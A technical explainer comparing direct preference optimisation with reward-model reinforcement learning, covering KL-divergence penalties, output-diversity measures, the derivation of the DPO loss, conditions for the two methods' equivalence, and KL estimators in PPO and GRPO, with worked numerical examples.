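# Direct preference optimisation and reward-model reinforcement learning: how each keeps a language model near its starting point, and what each does to output diversity

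## Preference fine-tuning, and how drift and diversity are measured

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in building a chat model in which developers train it on comparisons between answers. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or parts of words) and writes by drawing one token after another. Preference fine-tuning shifts those probabilities towards the kind of answer that people, or another AI system, judged better. The older of the two dominant methods trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train the language model to earn higher scores. It is widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods start from a model that already writes well, and developers want to improve its answers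 without damaging its other abilities. They also want its answers to stay varied where variety is useful, but preference training often makes them less so.

### The training stages

Preference fine-tuning usually follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may respond with three more, because lists of questions are common on the web. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers high probability.

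A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response recommends blotting, cold water and a wool detergent. The other opens with a paragraph on the history of wool and then recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. A labeller picks the first, which becomes the chosen response, and the second becomes the rejected one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Real datasets have much the same form. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by contracted annotators. Lambert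 reports in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that most DPO now relies on labels from a strong language model rather than from people.

Reward-model RL uses preference pairs to train a language model in two steps. Developers first train the reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, to tend to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Then the language model, which RL researchers call the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores each response, developers subtract a penalty for drift, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. This second step doesn't use the pairs directly, so the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model, which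 will sometimes have to score responses unlike any that a labeller compared.

DPO needs no reward model and no sampling. Its loss uses the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, under both the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities grows under the policy relative to the gap under the frozen copy. Since the frozen copy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. The responses need not come from the model being trained. In one recipe that Lambert describes, used for the open model Olmo 3, a large model generates the chosen response and a very small one generates the rejected response.

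Neither method has replaced the other. Several open models of late 2025, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, went through a DPO-type stage, and some developers run RL after it. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

### The reference model is usually not the base model

Developers measure drift from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues give the main reason. In the standard procedure, labellers compare responses generated by the SFT model, so the reward model is most accurate on that kind of text, and its scores stay reliable if the policy stays near the SFT model. When they use someone else's preference pairs and the SFT model behind them is unavailable, they build a substitute by training on the chosen responses alone. There is also a practical reason to use the SFT model, since a penalty for leaving the base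 model would pull the policy back towards behaviour that SFT had just removed. *SuperHF*, a 2023 paper on a related training method, offers some evidence for this. It compared runs from a raw LLaMA model with runs from an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned start gave both high reward and varied completions over a wider range of penalty strengths.

Because the reference is the SFT model, the drift figures in this literature leave out any change made by SFT. The policy and the reference are the same model when preference training begins, so measured drift starts at zero, however far SFT has already moved the model from its base. That earlier move can be large. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from stage to stage. In the models that reason step by step before answering,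 SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. In the models that answer directly, the loss after SFT was 38%.

The papers use the word "base" for different kinds of model. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean their SFT model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure how far training moves a "base" model, but in their language experiments that model is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Two papers can therefore report the same distance from "the base model" while measuring from different kinds of starting model.

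### KL divergence, in both directions

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response y to a prompt x, and compare its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference by taking the logarithm of their ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This log-ratio is zero where the two models agree, positive where the policy has made the response more likely and negative where it has made it less likely. Reverse KL is the average of the log-ratio over responses that the policy would write:

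KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Forward KL swaps the two models throughout, so the average runs over responses that the reference would write:

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. The KL divergence is never negative in either direction, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

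A case with just two possible responses, A and B, shows how the directions come apart. Let the reference give each a probability of 0.5, and let training push the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The reverse KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. The forward KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. The gap widens as the policy abandons B:

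| Policy's probability of A | Policy's probability of B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Forward KL grows without limit as the policy stops writing a response that the reference would still write, while reverse KL levels off. Forward KL is therefore commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the labels for exactly these two quantities. Reverse KL still penalises a policy that collapses to a single mode. In the last row of the table, the term for B vanishes, but the term for A has grown, and the total is 0.69 nats. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, therefore overstates the case when it concludes that a policy can collapse this way without penalty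 because a response with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. Dropping only rare responses does add very little to reverse KL. If a policy never writes the least likely 5% of the reference's responses and keeps the others in proportion, the reverse KL is −ln 0.95, about 0.05 nats, while the forward KL is infinite.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that, for a real language model, the sum runs over infinitely many strings, so researchers can't expect to compute it exactly. Instead, they sample responses from the policy, average the log-ratios, and average again over prompts. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, nine samples in ten give +0.59 and the tenth gives −1.61, so a small, unlucky batch can average below zero.

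The figures also depend on whether a paper measures whole responses or single tokens. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that, for texts of a fixed length, the sequence-level KL equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along the text. An average of 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token response gives 10 nats for the sequence, so two papers may report 0.05 and 10 for the same model. A policy that only learns to write longer answers can also increase its sequence-level KL with no change in the per-token average. The derivation requires the preceding text to come from the first of the two models, which for reverse KL is the policy. Per-token comparisons along the responses in a fixed dataset,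 such as the one DPO trains on, therefore do not measure the sequence-level reverse KL.

### Measures of diversity

Entropy is the most direct measure of variety in a probability distribution: H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x). Its exponential is the effective number of options. A policy that gives 100 responses equal probability has an entropy of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and 100 effective options. Entropy over whole responses is as hard to compute as KL, so many papers report the average entropy of the next token, which is easy to compute but can mislead. A model can have high token entropy because it varies between words such as "use" and "apply", yet recommend the same detergent every time. Another can have low average token entropy because only its first word is uncertain, even though that word leads to one of several entirely different plans. Partly for this reason, *Attributing Mode Collapse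 in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates token-level diversity from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

The other measures work on samples of finished text. The simplest, distinct n-grams, is the number of different runs of n consecutive words or tokens in a set of responses, divided by the total number of runs. Long texts repeat themselves more, which lowers the ratio, so Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both use a length-adjusted version, averaged over n from 1 to 5. The measure detects only differences in wording, so sixteen paraphrases of the same advice about wool score well on it.

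Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A second, smaller network turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. The 62% and 38% losses in Olmo 3 are on this scale. Its weakness is that it saturates as the number of different answers grows. Suppose 16 responses fall into equal groups, identical within a group and wholly dissimilar between groups. Two groups give a distance of 0.53, four give 0.80, and eight give 0.93, so doubling the number of different answers from four to eight adds only 0.13.

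Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure without this defect. They divide the n-by-n matrix of similarities between n responses by n, then take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is an effective number of different responses, from 1 when all are identical to n when all are completely dissimilar. In the example above it is exactly 2, 4 and 8. The user supplies the similarity function, so the score is only as good as the embedding used to compute similarity.

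Where a task has checkable answers, researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This measure depends on both accuracy and variety. For example, two models can each be right half the time on a single try but differ widely in pass@16. If one always solves the same half of the problems and never the others, its pass@16 is 50%. If the other has an even chance on every problem at every attempt, its pass@16 is above 99.99%.

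Sample-based measures of diversity can be applied to any set of responses, so Kirk and colleagues distinguished diversity per prompt from diversity across prompts, a distinction that later work has kept. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Diversity per prompt is the score of the 16 responses to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. Diversity across prompts is the score of a single set made up of the first response to each prompt. A model that has one fixed answer for each question has no diversity per prompt but may have plenty across prompts. If it also opens every reply with the same compliment and closes with the same offer of help, it loses some diversity across prompts as well. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspected the metrics, which suit short outputs, because answers to these instructions are long and RLHF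 models write longer ones than SFT models do. Their diversity results therefore come from summarisation.

### Why KL does not measure diversity

It is tempting to treat drift as a stand-in for lost variety. An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma shows what is wrong with this:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ_y π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The KL divergence from the policy to the reference model has two terms: the policy's entropy, and a measure of how improbable the policy's responses are under the reference. The second term can grow large even when entropy does not change.

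A larger reverse KL from the reference does not necessarily mean less diversity. Suppose the reference answers a question in English, choosing almost evenly among 100 responses, but one time in a million answers in French, again choosing evenly among 100. If training produces a policy that always answers in French and uses all 100 French responses equally, the reverse KL is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8 nats. The entropy is still 4.6 nats, and the effective number of responses is still 100. A second policy that always gives the same one of the 100 English responses has a reverse KL of only 4.6 nats, about a third of the first policy's, but its entropy is zero.

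Experiments disagree on whether a stronger KL penalty preserves output diversity. Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to see whether holding the policy nearer the SFT model would restore diversity, but diversity per prompt fell. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075 and found that the higher one gave more varied outputs but lower reward. In *SuperHF*, training with no penalty led to near-identical completions, while a coefficient of 0.35 kept their similarity close to the original LLaMA model's. A stronger penalty probably protects diversity in many set-ups, but Kirk's result came from an ordinary PPO run on a standard task, so a low KL figure cannot replace sampling the model and measuring how much its answers differ.

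## The objective both methods share, and how DPO is derived from it

Reward-model RL and DPO start from the same optimisation problem:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r(x,y) of the responses y that the policy writes to the training prompts x. The second is the reverse KL, averaged over the same prompts and multiplied by β, which sets the trade-off between the two. With β = 0.1, a policy that moves one nat further from the reference has to gain more than 0.1 in average reward to improve the objective. Reinforcement learning searches for the best policy by trial and error, while DPO uses the fact that the problem has an exact solution.

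### The optimum

The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. It is older than DPO; Rafailov and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning work going back to 2007.

The proof is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives −β log[π/(π_ref exp(r/β))]. The bottom of that fraction is Z(x) π*(y|x), by the definition of π*. So the objective equals

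β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and the objective is lower by β KL(π‖π*) for any other policy π.

Take a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
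| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.215 | −0.620 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.054 | −0.620 |

Here Z is 1.859, and the reverse KL from the reference is about 0.11 nats. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731, so the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.62. A policy that always answered A would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty of 0.69 would reduce the objective to 0.31, below the untrained model's 0.5. B is still four times as likely as C, because the two have equal rewards and changing the odds between them would not raise the objective. A smaller β would move more probability to A. Any response with zero probability under the reference would stay at zero whatever its reward.

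Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real language model, for the same reason as with the KL divergence, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. So the formula describes the best policy but doesn't give developers a practical way to sample from it. Reward-model RL avoids this problem by adjusting the policy a little at a time, which doesn't require Z(x).

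### From preferences to a reward

The objective takes the reward as given, but developers only have preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two by assuming that labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂|x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the example, labellers would choose A over B 73% of the time and split evenly between B and C. (That 73% matches A's probability under π* only because the reference happens to give A exactly one half.)

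To train a reward model, developers pick the scores that make the observed labels most probable. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L_R = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

This is an ordinary classification loss. It is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. If 73% of labellers choose A over B and 27% choose B over A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's, since a larger gap raises the loss on the minority labels more than it lowers it on the rest. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer for the score.

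### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This holds for any reward function and the policy that is optimal for it. It looks useless at first, because Z(x) is still there. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

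p(y₁ ≻ y₂|x) = σ(β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

The probability of a preference now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to fit it to the labels just as one would fit a reward model:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), as the score. Minimising it fits a reward model whose optimal policy is already known to be π. The normalising term also cancels when labellers rank several responses to one prompt instead of comparing two.

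The three-response example confirms the algebra. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. At π*, the implicit rewards are 0.380 for A and −0.620 for B and C, as in the table's last column. The gap is 1 between A and B and 0 between B and C, which reproduces the labellers' 73% and 50%. Given enough labels on all the pairs, the DPO loss is therefore lowest at π*, and it can be calculated without Z, which is 1.859 in this example.

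### No reward is out of reach

Rafailov and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every reward function is equivalent to one with the form of the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (5, 4, 4) for the three responses are equivalent. Such a shift changes no preference probability, because it cancels in Bradley-Terry, and it doesn't change the optimal policy, because Z(x) absorbs it.

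We find it by subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the same class. By the rearranged formula, the result equals β log(π*/π_ref). In the example, subtracting 0.620 from (1, 0, 0) gives (0.380, −0.620, −0.620). Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one such member. With any other shift, the values π_ref exp(r/β) would not sum to one, so they would not form a policy.

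DPO therefore does not restrict which rewards can be represented, as long as π can be any distribution. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular neural network can represent the required policy, or that training on a particular dataset will find it.

### What "equivalent" means

People often describe DPO as optimising the same objective as reward-model RL. Taken literally this is misleading, since DPO computes neither an expected reward nor a reverse KL. What the two methods share is an optimum. Both arrive at the π* that belongs to the labellers' true reward if:

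- the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers' preferences
- the data cover every response
- the policy class, meaning the set of distributions that the network can represent, contains π* (and, for reward-model RL, the reward model can represent the true reward)
- the optimisation succeeds.

**The preference model.** Bradley-Terry doesn't allow cycles, but human preferences contain them, and annotators differ in what they like, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider the model unreasonable for labels pooled across raters, and large datasets need such pooling. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and compare every pair equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so both methods would leave the policy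 at the reference even though the labels have a clear pattern. A bad preference model hurts both methods, but it needn't make their results differ. Swamy and colleagues prove that when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, both methods have the same optima on a dataset of any size or coverage. Their proof assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best-fitting policy.

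The two methods share a set of optima but can end at different ones. If labellers only compare response A with response B, their labels fix the odds between A and B but do not constrain a third response, C. A reward model could give C any score, and DPO could give C any probability, including one that takes the policy far from the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the structural condition for comparisons to determine a whole policy: for each prompt, a chain of comparisons must link every response to every other. Comparing A with B and B with C is enough to link all three. No real dataset links every string that a language model could write, so both methods depend on how their networks generalise to responses that nobody compared.

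Yang and colleagues also argue for a further condition, that π* must itself favour the chosen response, which it often doesn't. If the reward of 1 belonged to C instead of A, labellers would choose C over B 73% of the time, yet π* would give B a probability of 0.341 and C only 0.232, because the reference started with B four times as likely. They conclude that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases. But the derivation of DPO works whichever response π* favours. If 73% of the labels favour C and 27% favour B, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly this policy, which is also the one reward-model RL reaches. Yang and colleagues' proof counts each pair in one direction only, and then no finite gap minimises the loss, so DPO keeps raising C relative to B. This matters in practice because datasets often contain just one label per pair, but the problem comes from having too few labels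 per pair, and the reward-model loss has it too.

**The policy class.** The derivation assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust each probability separately. They show that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the network can express, using a measure of closeness that depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

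In the counterexample, three responses have rewards of 3 (the best), 2 (the middling one) and 1 (the worst), and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, and raising the probability of the middling response necessarily lowers that of the best. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. To match those labels, DPO has to raise the middling response relative to the worst, so the best response loses probability. With β = 10, the average reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97. A reward model that can score each response separately would learn the right rewards, and RL on the same one-parameter policy would move the parameter in the opposite direction, raising the average reward to about 2.02. The example assumes unlimited clean data and a reference that covers every response, so DPO's failure here is due only to the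 restricted policy class.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked through the combinations. They judged each method by the shared objective under the true reward, with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π*** | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
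| **Policy class does not** | Reward-model RL is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

They also give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of the two. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token based on everything that might follow. The policy's target therefore combines the reward with how the reference model tends to continue the text. However, Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly build both from the same network.

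Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reward-model RL did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The experiment used an online version of DPO, which samples new responses during training, so it does not directly test the usual offline version.

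The two methods share an optimum, but training may not reach it. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, PPO earned less reward than DPO at the same KL, even with access to the true reward function. PPO must therefore have stopped short of the best trade-off between reward and KL. For DPO, Raheja and Pochhi stress that the link to the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, so a developer who stops training earlier can't rely on it.

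### Limited data and imperfect rewards

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, asked how fast each method improves with more preference pairs. They studied a simplified setting in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities, up to normalisation, are a weighted sum of d_P features. Their measure of error is the shortfall in true reward against the best possible policy. Leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty itself, and factors for how well the data cover the features, the error from n pairs is of the order of

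- √(d_R/n) for reward-model RL
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

At a fixed β, four times as much data halves the error of reward-model RL and quarters that of DPO. DPO should therefore have the smaller error once the pairs greatly outnumber the features, and reward-model RL should do better when pairs are scarce, which Nika and colleagues regard as the usual case for large language models. DPO's error also grows as β shrinks, because a small β turns small mistakes about the reward into large changes in the policy. But a large β holds the policy back from the best responses. The best compromise is a β proportional to √(d_P/n), which brings DPO's error to √(d_P/n). Both errors then shrink at the same rate as data grows, and the method with fewer features to learn does better.

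If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, and the best available match is off by up to ε, the bound for reward-model RL gains a term of 2ε that no amount of data removes. For DPO, the extra term is at most 2ε and also shrinks with β, so a developer can reduce it by lowering β as the dataset grows. This result assumes that the policy class still contains the optimal policy, as in the top-right cell of the table above. It also makes low values of β look better than they are, because Nika and colleagues' measure counts only reward and does not penalise drift.

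Shi and colleagues kept the KL term in their measure and found that reward-model RL can need less data than DPO even when the reward and the policy have the same number of features, d. The gap appears when only k of the features matter to labellers. In a task with two-token responses and n preference pairs, a reward model fitted to exploit this has a squared error of about k log(d)/n in its estimated rewards, while no method of fitting the DPO policy can do better than about d/n once n is large. This is because the policy's target for the first token also depends on the reference model's probabilities for the second, which spreads a simple reward over many features. Reaching the faster rate requires a search over small sets of features, which takes a lot of computation, and Shi and colleagues prove only a slower rate for a less demanding method. They also trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000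 and 9,000 preference pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model did better than DPO as the pairs became fewer, both when labellers had judged overall quality and when they had judged safety.

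## How reward-model reinforcement learning penalises drift

In reward-model RL, developers measure drift on responses that the policy has just written, so the penalty always applies to the model's current output.

### One training step

Take the prompt about red wine on a wool jumper. The policy writes a response, and the reward model gives it 1.5. The response's log-probability is −60 under the policy and −66 under the reference, so the log-ratio is 6 nats. With β = 0.1, the net reward is

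r(x,y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = 1.5 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.9

The algorithm compares this with a baseline, an estimate of the net reward that the policy usually gets on this prompt. In the PPO set-up that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the estimate comes from a value head, which is an extra output on a network. If the baseline is 0.7, the response has an advantage of 0.2, and the update makes it slightly more likely. Suppose another response scores 1.8 but has log-probabilities of −60 and −75. Its penalty is 1.5, its net reward is 0.3 and its advantage is −0.4. The update makes it less likely, even though the reward model scored it higher. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

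The net reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses, equals the shared objective. For a single response, the log-ratio is negative if training has made that response less likely, and the penalty then increases its net reward. The reward model scores only the finished response, but implementations commonly apply the penalty at each token, since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens.

Because the policy writes the responses, the penalty applies even to behaviour that appears in no preference pair. If the model starts opening its answers with compliments that the reference would rarely write, the compliments appear in the samples with large log-ratios, and the next update penalises them. However, the penalty covers only the training prompts, so if these are all in English, it misses a change that shows up only in Portuguese. It can also miss changes in very rare responses, which may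 never appear in a batch.

### Clipping limits the size of an update

PPO has another safeguard, clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Developers usually sample a large batch of responses and make several updates from it. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, the version that wrote the batch. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where ρ = π/π_old

Here A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as when the policy wrote it, making it more likely still brings no further gain. (Updates for other tokens can still push it past that point.)

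The updated policy generates the next batch and becomes the new π_old, so the clipping limit is now measured from it. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% after one batch, 1.44% after two and 95% after 25, without any update crossing the limit. Clipping keeps each update close to the policy that generated its data, but limiting total drift requires a penalty tied to a fixed reference.

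Many recent systems both clip against π_old and subtract a KL penalty against π_ref. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a single formula that does both. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

Some KL penalties measure distance from a recent policy instead of the starting model, so they do not keep the model near its starting point. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline has a reverse-KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, relative to the policy that generated the latest batch. This penalty serves a similar purpose to clipping. Without the penalty, error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

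### Estimating KL from samples

The plain log-ratio is known as the K1 estimator. Two alternatives are in common use, and all three need only the probabilities of a sampled response or token:

- K1 = log(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½[log(π/π_ref)]²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

OpenAI used K1 to train InstructGPT in 2022, and DeepSeek used K3 for DeepSeekMath in 2024, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. In the earlier two-response example, the reference gives A and B 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

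| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the policy writes A | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Value when the policy writes B | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The true reverse KL is 0.37 nats, so K1 and K3 are right on average and K2 is not. K3 is also never negative. Its main advantage is low noise, but how much less noisy it is depends on how far the policy has moved. When the policy's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the standard deviation of K3 is about 36 times smaller than that of K1. At 0.9 and 0.1, the two are almost equally noisy.

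### In the reward or in the loss

Training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the penalty pushes the policy, so an accurate estimate of KL can still give an incorrect penalty. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, as in the worked step, or put it in the loss, where the training software differentiates the estimate itself. GRPO made putting it in the loss popular.

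*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out how the gradient depends on whether the estimate is put in the reward or in the loss. When the policy changes, the estimate's average over sampled responses can change because its value on each response changes, or because the policy writes the responses at different rates. A correct gradient includes both effects. Putting the estimate in the reward captures only the change in rates, while putting it in the loss captures only the change in values. For K1, the changes in value cancel out on average, so putting it in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty.

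The next table applies their formulas to the two-response example. Each number is the average gradient of the penalty as A becomes more likely, and a positive gradient pushes the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training real models.

| Estimator and placement | Policy gives A 0.9 | Policy gives A 0.99 | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
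| Correct reverse-KL gradient | 2.2 | 4.6 | |
| K1 in the reward | 2.2 | 4.6 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.2 | −44.9 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 4.4 | 49.5 | Stable |

Subtracting K3 from the reward has the wrong effect here. The penalty is 2.39 for B, which the policy now rarely produces, and only 0.14 for A, so it discourages B even more. In the real training runs, using K3 this way led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1.

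K3 in the loss pushes in the right direction, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient at each token, given the preceding text written by the policy, is that of the forward KL. This is why the push grows so quickly as B disappears. A developer who uses this common GRPO setting is therefore not optimising the objective DPO was derived from, even though the logged KL figure is a sound estimate of the reverse KL. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, while K1 in the reward left the policy with less entropy.

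Both problems have known fixes. K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, is a poor estimate of KL, but its derivative is the log-ratio times the derivative of log π, which is the correct gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 in the loss for this reason. DeepSeek kept K3 in the loss for V3.2 but multiplied it by π/π_old, which restores the missing effect at the token level. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the uncorrected version makes updates noisy and training unstable because it puts unbounded weight on tokens that have become much rarer than they were under the reference.

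The size of the effect on performance is less certain. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics and compared the two stable settings. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by average relative margins of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The reward came from checking the final answer. The algebra is the same with a reward model, but the size of the advantage may differ.

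### How far a penalised policy can move

The penalty puts a ceiling on drift if rewards are bounded. Suppose every score lies between −R′ and R′. The reference has a KL of zero from itself, so its value on the objective is simply its average reward. A trained policy that does at least as well on the objective satisfies

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

Rearranging gives

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π[r] − E_ref[r])/β ≤ 2R′/β

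With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ceiling is 20 nats. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove the bound for the exact optimum. The argument above assumes only that the trained policy scores at least as well on the objective as the reference, so it also covers runs that stop early.

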